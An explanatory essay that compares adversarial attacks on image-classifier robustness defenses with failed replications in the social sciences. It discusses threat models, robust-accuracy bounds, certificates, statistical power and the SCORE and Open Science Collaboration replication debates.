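# Adversarial breaks and failed replications as evidence against machine learning claims

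## Two ways a published claim gets tested

Adversarial machine learning studies how models behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Many of its papers propose a way to make a model harder to fool and report how well the model resisted attack. Many others attack one of those proposed defenses and report the results. In psychology, economics, medicine and most other fields that rely on statistics, critics usually test a published finding by replication, which means running the study again with new data to see whether the result is the same.

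A successful attack is harder to dispute than a failed replication. If a paper claims that a model withstands every attack of a stated kind, a critic can produce an input on which the model fails, and anyone with a copy of the model can check it. If a replication fails, the original authors can reply that the new study was too small or changed something important, and sometimes they are right. Carlini (2024) writes in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that in most fields, a researcher who thinks someone else's work is wrong can only "complain bitterly" and hope that people listen, whereas in security "you can just break it". He has broken more than 30 published proposals.

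### Fooling an image classifier

A digit classifier receives a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs one of the ten digits. Each pixel in the picture is a number between 0.0 (black) and 1.0 (white). An attacker starts with a picture that the model correctly classifies as a 7 and may change each pixel by at most 0.3, so a black pixel can become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7. The picture gets murkier, but a person still sees a 7. Carlini shows one such picture with a speckle that looks random but that he chose deliberately, and a simple classifier labels it a 0.

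That picture is an adversarial example, an input altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. The limit here applies to each pixel separately and is called a max-norm or L∞ limit. For color photographs, researchers usually set it much tighter. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses 8/255 of the pixel range, the most common choice for CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. People often cannot see a change of that size. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda and an altered copy that look identical to people, though the model names the animal correctly only in the original.

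Why should such small changes matter? *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) answers with a short calculation about the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "7". An attacker who wants to lower that score darkens every pixel whose weight is positive and brightens every pixel whose weight is negative, each by the full amount allowed. Write w for the list of weights, δ for the list of changes and ε for the limit per pixel. The largest shift that the attacker can produce is then

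$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top \delta = \epsilon \|w\|_1,$$

which is the limit multiplied by the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Some invented numbers make the point. A digit picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights. If each has a size of only 0.01, then moving one pixel by 0.3 shifts the score by 0.003, but moving all of them in the harmful direction shifts it by about 2.35 (leaving aside that no pixel can go below 0 or above 1). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.08. Real networks are more complicated than this, but the same thing can happen in them: many weak influences, each harmless alone, all pushed the same way.

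The gap between 0.08 and 2.35 is also why researchers attack models, searching directly for failures, instead of just trying them on noisy inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A tester who runs a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they can hardly tell this system from one that never fails.

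### Defenses and what counts as breaking one

A defense is a change to a model or system meant to make it withstand attacks. The designer might train the model on attacked pictures or clean up each picture before the model classifies it. According to Carlini, the strongest defense papers on handwritten digits claim, for example, that a model is 95% accurate when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3. This figure is the model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change to each.

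The threat model defines what is "allowed" by stating what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. An attacker of the digit classifier might want any wrong answer or a particular one, while a malware author only needs a detector to pass the malware as harmless. The attacker might know the model's complete inner workings (a white-box attack) or might only be able to send it inputs and read the answers (a black-box attack). Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They borrow this rule from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle is that a user may keep a key secret, but the security of the system must not depend on keeping the method secret.

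Carlini and colleagues also argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. If the attacker has no limit, a critic can refute the claim by painting over the 7 with a 0. If the designer sets the limit only after seeing the attack, no attack ever counts. The per-pixel limit solves this problem, but they concede that it captures human perception only roughly and that real attackers need not respect it. They defend using it anyway on the grounds that a model that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing under the per-pixel limit, however, is little evidence of how a model would fare against real attackers.

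An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. Most strong attacks on image classifiers calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it pushes the model towards a mistake, then take a small step in that direction and repeat. Some defenses disrupt this calculation without fixing the model's mistakes. A ready-made attack then fails, but an attacker who understands the defense can estimate the right directions another way, for example by sending the model many slightly different pictures and comparing its outputs. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues consider a test with attacks that ignore the defense to be "of very limited utility".

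A break is a demonstrated attack, within the threat model, that lowers a defense's accuracy below what its authors claimed. If they claimed 95% accuracy under attack on a test set of 10,000 pictures, the critic has to show more than 500 errors. The critic can publish the altered pictures so that anyone can check that each one stays within the threat model's limit and count the wrong answers.

### Popper's asymmetry

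The logic that gives a break its force is older than computers. Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, points out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. One black swan, on the other hand, is enough to show that the conclusion is false. Observations of particular cases never add up to a universal statement, but they can contradict one, and so a theory that passes a test has only temporary support, because the next test may overthrow it. The same holds for the claim that no change of up to 0.3 per pixel makes a certain model misread a certain 7. A million harmless changes leave the claim unproven, and one harmful change refutes it. (Philosophers have objected that tests in working science also depend on instruments and background assumptions, any of which may be at fault.)

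Because a classifier is a mathematical object, researchers can prove for some classifiers that no allowed change to a given input alters the answer. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers only the inputs for which researchers have completed it. Carlini and colleagues note that the best defenses without proofs often appear far more robust than anything researchers can certify. Most published robustness figures are therefore based on failed attacks.

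### Replication and statistical power

A replication tests an earlier finding with new, independent evidence. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, add that researchers must accept, before the result is in, that agreement would raise their confidence in the finding and disagreement would lower it. Exact repetition is impossible, because the second study has different participants, at another time and often in another country. A failed replication may therefore mean that the original result was a fluke, that the replication missed a real effect, or that the effect depends on some condition that the replication lacked and nobody had thought to mention. Whether a replication counts as a failure can also depend on the criterion used. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 claims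 from 164 papers and judged the outcomes by 13 criteria. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across those criteria.

A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* gives about 80% as the usual target in psychology and education, and explains that researchers seldom aim much higher because they would often need hundreds of participants or more. A study planned to that standard misses a real effect of the expected size one time in five. Power can fall steeply as the effect shrinks. *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy* describes an experiment on whether prompting people to feel empathy makes them share more money with a stranger. The experiment had a 99% chance of detecting a large effect and an 81% chance of detecting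 a moderate one, but only a 20% chance of detecting a small one.

Those percentages determine how strongly a null result (a study that detects no effect) counts as evidence against an effect. By convention, a study usually has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists, and so a 95% chance of correctly detecting nothing. If the prompt had a large effect, this experiment would miss it only about 1% of the time, so a null result would be strong evidence against a large effect. If the prompt had a small effect, the experiment would miss it 80% of the time, which is not very different from 95%, so a null result would be almost no evidence against a small effect.

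The difficulty remains even when replications have high power. The replications by Tyner and colleagues had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original papers had reported. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined the statistical methods for declaring such replications a success or a failure, and concluded that one original study and one replication often hold too little information for a definite answer. Part of the reason is that a small original study gives an imprecise estimate, and a larger replication cannot make up for that.

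### Where the contrast gives out

Carlini's contrast is sharpest for worst-case claims, meaning claims that something holds for every allowed input. Many machine learning claims are average-case claims, about a mean or a rate. For example, a paper may report that one model is more accurate than another, or that a new training method lowers the rate of harmful answers. One bad answer does not contradict such a claim, since a low rate of bad answers still includes some. The critic has to estimate the rate from a sample, and so faces the psychologist's problems of sample size, power, and whether the new test conditions match the old ones. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, similarly note that Popper's account of refutation does not directly carry over to probabilistic hypotheses, because they are not universal statements.

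When an attack fails to break a worst-case claim, the result is about as ambiguous as a null result in psychology, because the model may be robust or the attack may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out, because a better attack could lower it.

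The bound can be loose. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites a 2020 test in which Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 49 defenses. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. These proportions may not hold for newer defenses, because authors can now run AutoAttack before they publish. But the results show that a failed attack could be weak evidence of robustness when the people who built the defense also chose the attack.

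Before collecting any data, a psychologist can calculate the chance that a study of 200 people will miss an effect of a given size. Someone who has spent a month attacking a defense without success has no comparable formula for the chance that they failed to think of an attack that works.

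## Stating the claim so that a counterexample can refute it

Suppose a paper proposing a defense claims that its digit classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. A critic then publishes a picture of a 7, altered within that limit, which the classifier labels a 0. Whether the picture refutes the claim depends on what "robust" was meant to cover. The claim has at least three readings, and the picture refutes two of them but is only weak evidence against the third.

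### Three readings of one sentence

Here f(x) is the label the model gives to picture x, and y(x) is the correct label. As before, δ is the list of pixel changes and ε is the limit per pixel. On the most ambitious reading, the claim is universal: the model gives the correct label for every picture and every allowed change.

$$\forall x \;\; \forall \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon : \quad f(x+\delta) = y(x)$$

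(The symbol ∀ means "for every".) One adversarial example refutes this claim. So does any ordinary picture that the model misclassifies, because the allowed changes include leaving the picture unchanged. Nearly every model misclassifies some ordinary pictures, so a critic rarely needs an adversarial example.

If "every picture" means every possible arrangement of pixel values, the claim that no change within the limit alters the model's answer is false for any model that gives more than one answer. With a limit of 0.3, anyone can turn a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 0 in four steps that each move every pixel by at most 0.25. If no such step could change the model's answer, the model would have to give the 0 the same label as the 7. Authors therefore have to state which pictures their claim covers.

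The simplest claim that a counterexample can refute is that a model classifies one image, say a certain 7 in the test set, correctly after every allowed change to it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call an image robust when this is true, counting only altered images whose pixels stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. One adversarial example refutes the claim completely and a certificate proves it, but either result applies only to that image.

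Defense papers usually report robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures for which the single-image claim is true. For n test pictures x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ,

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \right].$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the model is right about the altered picture and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum gives the score under the worst allowed change, so a picture scores 1 only if the model gets every allowed version of it right. Adding up these scores and dividing by n gives robust accuracy, the share of pictures that score 1. A published robust accuracy is awkward to refute because a counterexample shows only that one picture scores 0, while the claim is about the average over all n pictures.

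The minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker may choose a different change and a different method of attack for each picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take the worst result for each picture before averaging, instead of averaging each attack separately and reporting the most successful one. If one attack causes errors on 300 of 1,000 pictures and another causes errors on 300 different ones, reporting the most successful attack gives an accuracy of 70%, but taking the worst result for each picture gives 40%. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks mentioned above, takes the worst result for each picture by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*).

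### Which model, and which pictures

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask authors to make specific, testable claims. Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031. To test such a claim, a critic also needs to be able to obtain the model and to know which images the 90% refers to, usually the standard test set of a named dataset.

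The formula holds the model f fixed. If the authors release the trained model, the critic can attack the same model that the claim is about. If they release only a description, the critic has to build and train a copy, and any disagreement resembles a failed replication because the copy may not match the original. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found complete source code for four of them. According to Carlini and colleagues, that team spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

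Authors may also intend a broader claim about the population of training runs, that models trained by their method reach 90%. Breaking one model shows what happened in only one run, so a critic who wants to refute the broader claim should train several models or explain why the attack would work on any of them. Such an explanation is often available, because many attacks exploit the design of the defense rather than an accident of its training.

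### Attacks give a ceiling and certificates give a floor

Computing R exactly requires determining, for each picture, whether any allowed change is harmful. Croce and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve it quickly, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Researchers therefore usually find upper and lower bounds on R instead.

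Suppose that r of the n pictures really are robust. An attack finds harmful changes for k pictures (counting pictures that the model already got wrong unaltered). None of these k can be among the r, so r is at most n − k. A verifier, a program that searches for certificates, finds them for m pictures. All of these m must be among the r, so r is at least m. Dividing by n gives

$$\frac{m}{n} \;\le\; R(\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{n-k}{n}.$$

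The remaining n − k − m pictures are undecided. The attack has failed on them and so has the verifier. A second attack can only add to k, which lowers the ceiling, and a second verifier can only add to m, which raises the floor. No amount of failed attacking raises the floor, however. (Everything here assumes that the altered pictures stay within the limit and that the proofs are correct. Some certificates for randomized models hold only with a stated probability.)

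Tjeng and colleagues measured how wide the gap between the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy can be. They wrote a small digit classifier's behavior as a set of linear equations and yes-or-no variables, so that a solver, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within the allowed changes or proves that none exists. With a large limit of 0.4 per pixel, a strong conventional attack caused errors on 39.22% of the test pictures, which gave an upper bound of 60.78% on robust accuracy. The best earlier certificates gave a lower bound of 37.51%. The solver reached a definite answer for every picture and showed that the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. The conventional attack had missed adversarial examples for 976 of the 10,000 test pictures.

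That method can be too slow to give an exact answer for networks that are larger or less suited to it. Tjeng and colleagues gave the solver 20 minutes per image, and for one of their digit classifiers they could establish only that robust accuracy was between 69% and 86%.

Newer work shows that the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be narrow or very wide. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and tested both with the common perturbation limit of 8/255. The first, trained on attacked pictures in the usual way, kept 41.99% accuracy against AutoAttack. They estimated its certified accuracy at roughly zero, after the verifier failed to settle any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The second, trained to imitate the first while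 staying easy to verify, kept 36.69% accuracy against AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.84%, leaving fewer than one picture in a hundred undecided.

The bounds do not settle which network is more robust. The second network's robust accuracy will stay at about 36% whatever new attacks are developed. The first could be better, at up to 42%, or a future attack could show that it is much worse. Its floor near zero is not evidence that it is worse, because certificates can be missing for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model. A verifier that uses loose approximations fails to certify pictures that are in fact robust, and the count can also drop when researchers train a network to suit one verifier and test it with another. The second network's narrow bracket also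 came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, 53.69% against 73.55% for the first.

Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on robustness in their public leaderboard of defenses because, they argue, these are usually much closer to the true value than lower bounds are.

### One adversarial example among 1,000 pictures

Suppose a paper claims that its model has 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 specified test images. Under the paper's own attack, the model was still correct on 600 of them. A critic then finds an adversarial example for one of those 600.

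Suppose a paper reports that a defense has 60.0% robust accuracy, based on 600 of 1,000 test images, and a critic finds an adversarial example for one of the 600. That example would refute a universal claim of robustness, or a claim about that image alone. But it only lowers the robust accuracy to 59.9%. The reported figure is now false and should be corrected, but the change is too small to affect anyone's decision to use the defense. To show that the model is only half as robust as claimed, the critic needs adversarial examples for 300 of the 600 images, and to show that it has no robustness at all, the critic needs them for all 600.

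| Further pictures the critic breaks | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% |
| 100 | 50.0% |
| 300 | 30.0% |
| 600 | 0.0% |

Athalye and colleagues write that a critic has to demonstrate only one way of bypassing a defense, whereas the defender must show that no attack can succeed. By "one way" they mean one method of attack, which they run on many pictures. One defense they studied, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column of a thermometer, so that an attacker cannot calculate which small changes would help. The paper that proposed it combined it with training on attacked pictures and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with that paper's attack, then lowered the accuracy to 30% with their own. On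 the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, that is about 5,000 more errors.

One of the nine papers in the same study proposed a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked pictures. Under attack, the model classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so Athalye and colleagues had thousands of adversarial examples. They concluded that these did not invalidate the paper's claims, because its authors had never claimed higher accuracy. One striking picture that fools the model would not refute the paper either, because the paper already reported that such attacks often succeed.

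How many new errors it takes to refute a claim about accuracy under attack depends on the claim. The 2021 version of the leaderboard kept by Croce and colleagues listed the best CIFAR-10 defense at 66.56% and the next best at 65.87%, a gap of 69 pictures in 10,000. An attack that fooled the leader on 70 more pictures, but found no new errors in the runner-up, would refute the claim to first place but hardly affect the claim that the leader withstands attack on roughly two thirds of pictures.

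### Same pictures, new pictures

The argument so far has involved no statistics, because the model is deterministic (it always gives the same answer to the same input) and the list of pictures is fixed. When the critic publishes 300 altered pictures, everyone who runs the model on them gets the same 300 wrong answers. Nobody has to infer an error rate from a sample, so there is no significance test to dispute. The attack program may start from random changes and find slightly different examples on different runs, but the critic can pool the runs, because an altered picture that fools the model once will always fool it. Croce and colleagues admit only deterministic models to their leaderboard, partly because a randomized model may give different answers to the same picture, which requires a different definition of robust accuracy.

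This certainty holds for the 1,000 pictures on the list. Most readers care about pictures that the model has not seen yet, and for them the 1,000 pictures are a sample. If the authors drew them at random, and the model is robust on exactly 600, the usual 95% margin of error for the wider population is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.030,$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. With 10,000 pictures, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. Samples of the smaller size are common where attacks are slow. Athalye and colleagues themselves used 1,000 randomly selected pictures to test defenses on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

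The margin of error matters when a critic uses different pictures than the authors did. Suppose the critic runs the authors' attack on a new random sample of 1,000 pictures and gets 57%, a drop of 3 points. Both samples contribute error, and the difference between them has a margin of about 4.3 points, so the drop is unremarkable. If the critic had found a better attack and brought the original 1,000 pictures down to 57%, the drop would be real, though small. It is better for a critic to attack the original pictures before trying new ones.

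Sampling error can move the figure up or down by 3 points, but a better attack can only lower it. If 60% of the sample is still classified correctly under an attack, it is reasonable to conclude that robust accuracy on new pictures is no more than about 63%. The attack result gives no lower limit, but certificates can. If a verifier has certified 350 of the 1,000 pictures, the same calculation puts the robust share of the wider population at no less than about 32%.

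That lower limit is a weak guarantee because each certificate covers only its own picture. Carlini and colleagues rank certificates below proofs about cryptographic algorithms for this reason, since those proofs also cover future uses. Sampling only partly answers this objection. The rate carries over to new pictures as long as they resemble the old ones, but finding out whether a particular new picture is robust requires running the verifier on it.

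### Claims that are too good for any model

A critic can sometimes refute a robustness claim without using the model. In an example Carlini gives, the critic needs to know only the size of the allowed change.

Since pixels run from 0 to 1, none is further than 0.5 from the middle value of 0.5. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, they can therefore move every pixel of every picture to exactly 0.5. Write g for the resulting solid grey square. For each test picture, the change

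$$\delta_i = g - x_i \quad \text{satisfies} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 0.5,$$

so it is allowed, and all the test pictures turn into the same picture g. The model gives g one answer, perhaps "3". That answer is right for the pictures that started as 3s and wrong for all the others. With ten digits in equal numbers, the model is right about 10% of the pictures at most. (The standard MNIST test set contains slightly more 1s than other digits, which raises the ceiling to a little over 11%.)

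This argument applies to any model, regardless of how it works or how it was trained. Any paper that reports a higher figure at this limit must contain an error in its evaluation. A defense paper at IEEE S&P 2024 reported more than 60%, and its reviewers could have known from the graph alone that this was wrong. For a dataset with 100 equally common classes, the same argument gives a ceiling of 1%.

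Carlini found an even clearer case in a paper from the same conference a year earlier. According to one of its graphs, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 2.5 would succeed only about 30% of the time. A change of 1.0 per pixel is enough to turn any picture into any other, so a limit of 2.5 permits nothing more. The paper also reported that the classifier withstood an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the picture, an area that contains the whole of almost every digit.

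In all these cases, pictures with different correct labels can end up as the same input, which gives a more general test. If two test pictures of different digits differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the picture halfway between them lies within ε of both. The model can give that halfway picture only one label, so at least one of the two originals is not robust. If no picture belongs to more than one such pair, there are at least as many non-robust pictures as pairs. When ε is 0.5, every pair of pictures of different digits qualifies.

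At the limits researchers normally use, this test seldom exposes a false claim. With a limit of 0.3 on digits, two pictures would have to agree to within 0.6 at every pixel. Digits are nearly white strokes on a black background, so two different ones almost always have a pixel that is bright in one and dark in the other. A claim of 95% at 0.3 may be just as wrong as a claim of 60% at 0.5, but a critic has to find the adversarial examples to show it.

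## Weighing a failed replication

Unlike an adversarial example, a failed replication doesn't come with an altered image that others can check, so a reader has to ask how likely the replication was to fail even if the original claim were true, what the replicators counted as failure, and whether they tested that claim.

### What one failure does to the odds

Researchers usually call a replication a success if its result is statistically significant, meaning that it passes a test with the conventional 5% rate of false alarms, and points the same way as the original. False alarms point each way equally often, so when there is no effect, a replication has a 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck and a 97.5% chance of failing. When the effect is real and as large as the original study reported, the chance of failing is one minus the power. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the failure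 is without the effect than with it:

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{reported effect})} = \frac{0.975}{1 - \text{power}}$$

Multiplying the odds against the effect by this ratio gives the odds after the failure.

| Power | Likelihood ratio against the effect | Probability of the effect afterwards, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
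| 0.5 | 2 | 34% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 17% | 65% |
| 0.996 | 244 | 0.4% | 4% |

Someone who was 90% sure of an effect can reasonably still think it is probably real after a replication with the conventional power of 0.8 fails. A successful replication at the same power is much stronger evidence, because success is 32 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't (0.8 divided by 0.025). A success would therefore raise a reader's confidence in the effect from 50% to 97%.

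### The effect may be real but smaller

The bottom row of the table is less decisive than it looks because it compares only two possibilities, no effect and an effect exactly as large as the original study reported. The true effect may lie between them.

Published effects tend to be too large because journals prefer significant results. The usual measure of an effect here is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. A study of 60 people reaches significance only if its correlation is about 0.25 or more. If the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result in the right direction from such a study exaggerates the effect at least two and a half times.

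Replicators who assume the published correlation of 0.25 is correct need about 330 people for a power of 99.6%. If the true correlation is 0.10, the same sample gives them a power of only 44%, so the replication will probably fail even though the effect exists. If a reader initially gives equal probability to no effect, a correlation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.25, one failure changes those probabilities to about 63%, 36% and 0.3%. The failure nearly rules out an effect of the reported size but does little to settle whether there is any effect.

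How much a failed replication matters depends on what the paper claimed. If a school was going to pay for a teaching method because of a correlation of 0.25, the failure is reason enough not to, but it doesn't settle whether a theorist was right to predict only that the method would help a little.

### Half of the papers in SCORE

The replications by Tyner and colleagues mentioned earlier were part of SCORE, a large test of published claims funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department. They tested 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, education and neighboring fields. The replicators registered their designs and analyses in advance, put them through peer review, and used the original materials where relevant and available.

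Judged by significance and direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated, where a paper with several claims could count as a partial success. Counting every claim separately gives 151 of 274, or 55.1%. For 40.4% of the papers, the replication found nothing significant, and for 9.7% it found a significant result that contradicted the original pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other, so the typical finding went from accounting for about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

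Median power to detect the reported effects was high, and 86% of the replications had at least 75% power, while 94% had at least 50%. Even if every replication had the lowest power these figures allow, about 69% should have succeeded if the original effects were all real and as large as reported. Low power against the reported effects therefore cannot by itself explain a success rate near one half. Exaggerated original effects could explain much of the shortfall. Tyner and colleagues expected some shrinkage because they had selected only positive results. They also calculated the power to detect an effect three quarters as large as reported, and found a median of 94.5% for replications that collected new data and 83.7% for those that used existing data. But the median replication correlation was well under half the original one, and power to detect an effect that small would be lower.

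Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams began replications of 198 and finished 164. They took on studies they had the money and expertise to repeat, so the 49.3% is not a success rate for social science as a whole.

### Three criteria and three different answers

Significance in the original direction was only one of the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues used. They could not apply every criterion to every paper, which accounts for some of the spread in the success rates. The rate was lowest, at 28.6%, when success meant that the original estimate lay inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the new data reasonably well. It was highest, at 74.8%, when success meant that pooling the two studies in a meta-analysis gave an estimate that was significant in the original direction.

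These can conflict with the usual criterion, as the table shows for three possible replications of an original study of 206 people that found a correlation of 0.25. The numbers in the first row are SCORE's medians, and the other two rows are invented.

| Replication | Significant, same direction? | Original estimate inside the replication's interval? | Pooled result significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
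| 545 people, correlation 0.10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 545 people, correlation 0.05 | No | No | Yes |
| 50 people, correlation 0.10 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the replication's interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. It excludes both zero and the original estimate of 0.25, so there seems to be an effect, but a smaller one than reported. With only 50 people, the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.37. It includes both zero and the original estimate, so the replication passes only because its sample is too small to rule out either. Under the interval criterion, a replication also fails if its effect is significantly larger than the original.

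The pooled result is significant in all three rows because the original study contributes a strong result. Pooling makes sense if nobody selected the original study for its result, but SCORE included only positive findings, so pooling biased the results in favor of every claim.

None of the three criteria is the single correct one. The significance criterion tests whether an effect exists in the stated direction, and the interval criterion tests whether it is as large as reported. A paper can pass the first and fail the second, and a reader who knows only that it "failed to replicate" cannot tell which criterion it failed.

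### Did the replication test the same claim?

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals and found that 36% to 47% replicated, depending on the criterion. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, objected that the data were also consistent with a very high rate of reproducibility. They pointed out that many of the replications had changed the original study. One replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon, when the original had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service. Another study had mailed charity appeals to Koreans, but its replicators sent 771,408 emails to people all over the world, and almost nobody responded to any version of the appeal.

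Psychologists use the term "hidden moderator" for an unnoticed condition on which an effect depends. Such conditions are plausible because, as Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note, projects that ran the same study in many laboratories found that various effects differed significantly between laboratories, even though the researchers had carefully controlled the materials and procedures.

To estimate how many failures such differences would cause, Gilbert and colleagues used data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories had each tried to replicate 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as if it were the original and found that the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval 65.5% of the time. They therefore argued that about 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original effect was real.

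In reply, forty-four of the replicators noted in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016) that when one Many Labs result fell outside another's interval, it was too high about as often as too low. In their own project, 83% of the replications found smaller effects than the originals, and only 5% found clearly larger ones. This is a strong reply, because random differences between laboratories should make effects larger about as often as smaller. So either the original studies exaggerated their effects or faults in the replications reduced them.

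(Both sides were arguing about the interval criterion, which the psychologist Lakens (2016) thought the Open Science Collaboration should probably not have used at all. In his view there is no reliable benchmark to compare the resulting percentage with.)

Gilbert and colleagues blamed the failures on the replications. Before collecting data, the replicators had asked the original authors to endorse their plans. Replications with an endorsement succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the rest 15.4%. Anderson and colleagues answered that authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a test of it, and that in 18 of the 29 cases without an endorsement, the original authors had never replied. They added that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes to the original methods that Gilbert and colleagues gave as examples, and that a fourth example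 came from a study that had replicated.

*A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, by Gilbert, King and colleagues, describes a more troubling case. In the original study, white students at Stanford watched a video of Stanford students discussing admissions, in which a white student made offensive remarks about affirmative action. They looked longer at the one Black student in the video when they believed he could hear the remarks. The replicators showed the same video, in English, to students in Amsterdam, whose university has no comparable admissions process, and found no such effect. They then showed American students a version without the references to Stanford and came close to the original result (p = 0.078, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large). The project counted only the Amsterdam failure, but the American version also failed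 by the usual criterion of p below 0.05.

### How much doubt about the method is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability q that something in the replication's design kept it from detecting the effect, so that it would fail 97.5% of the time whether or not the effect is real. The chance of failure when the effect is real is then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{effect}) = 0.975\,q + (1-q)(1-\text{power}).$$

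With q at 20% and a power of 99.6%, the probability that the replication fails even though the claim is true is about 0.198, and the likelihood ratio falls from 244 to 4.9. A 20% chance that the method is flawed therefore makes a failed replication with near-perfect power no stronger as evidence than a flawless one with a power of 0.8. Repeating the same design adds little, because every repetition would share the flaw. However many repetitions fail, the likelihood ratio cannot rise above 1/q, which is 5 here.

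Researchers can test whether a flawed design caused a failed replication by changing the part that critics doubt. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten of the eleven studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the Open Science Collaboration's replication designs before it collected its data. Its researchers revised the ten designs, sent them to expert reviewers, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories each, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. If flaws in the old designs had hidden real effects, the new designs should have found larger ones. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the new, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

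Faults that experts could identify in advance do not explain the failures in those ten studies. Someone can still propose a moderator that no expert thought of, but a claim that an effect appears "under the right conditions" predicts nothing until its defenders say what the conditions are. If they name the conditions only after each failure, they are like the designer who sets the limit on pixel changes only after seeing the attack.

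### A confound that came to light afterwards

Sometimes a replication's data have a flaw that nobody could have found by reading its plan. In *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, Bressan (2019) reanalyzed two failed replications of her own earlier study, which had reported that women with partners found single men more attractive than men in relationships during the fertile part of their cycle. Each participant rated 12 photographs of men captioned as single or attached. Four versions of the photo album put the captions on different faces, and in two of them the "single" men happened to be better looking.

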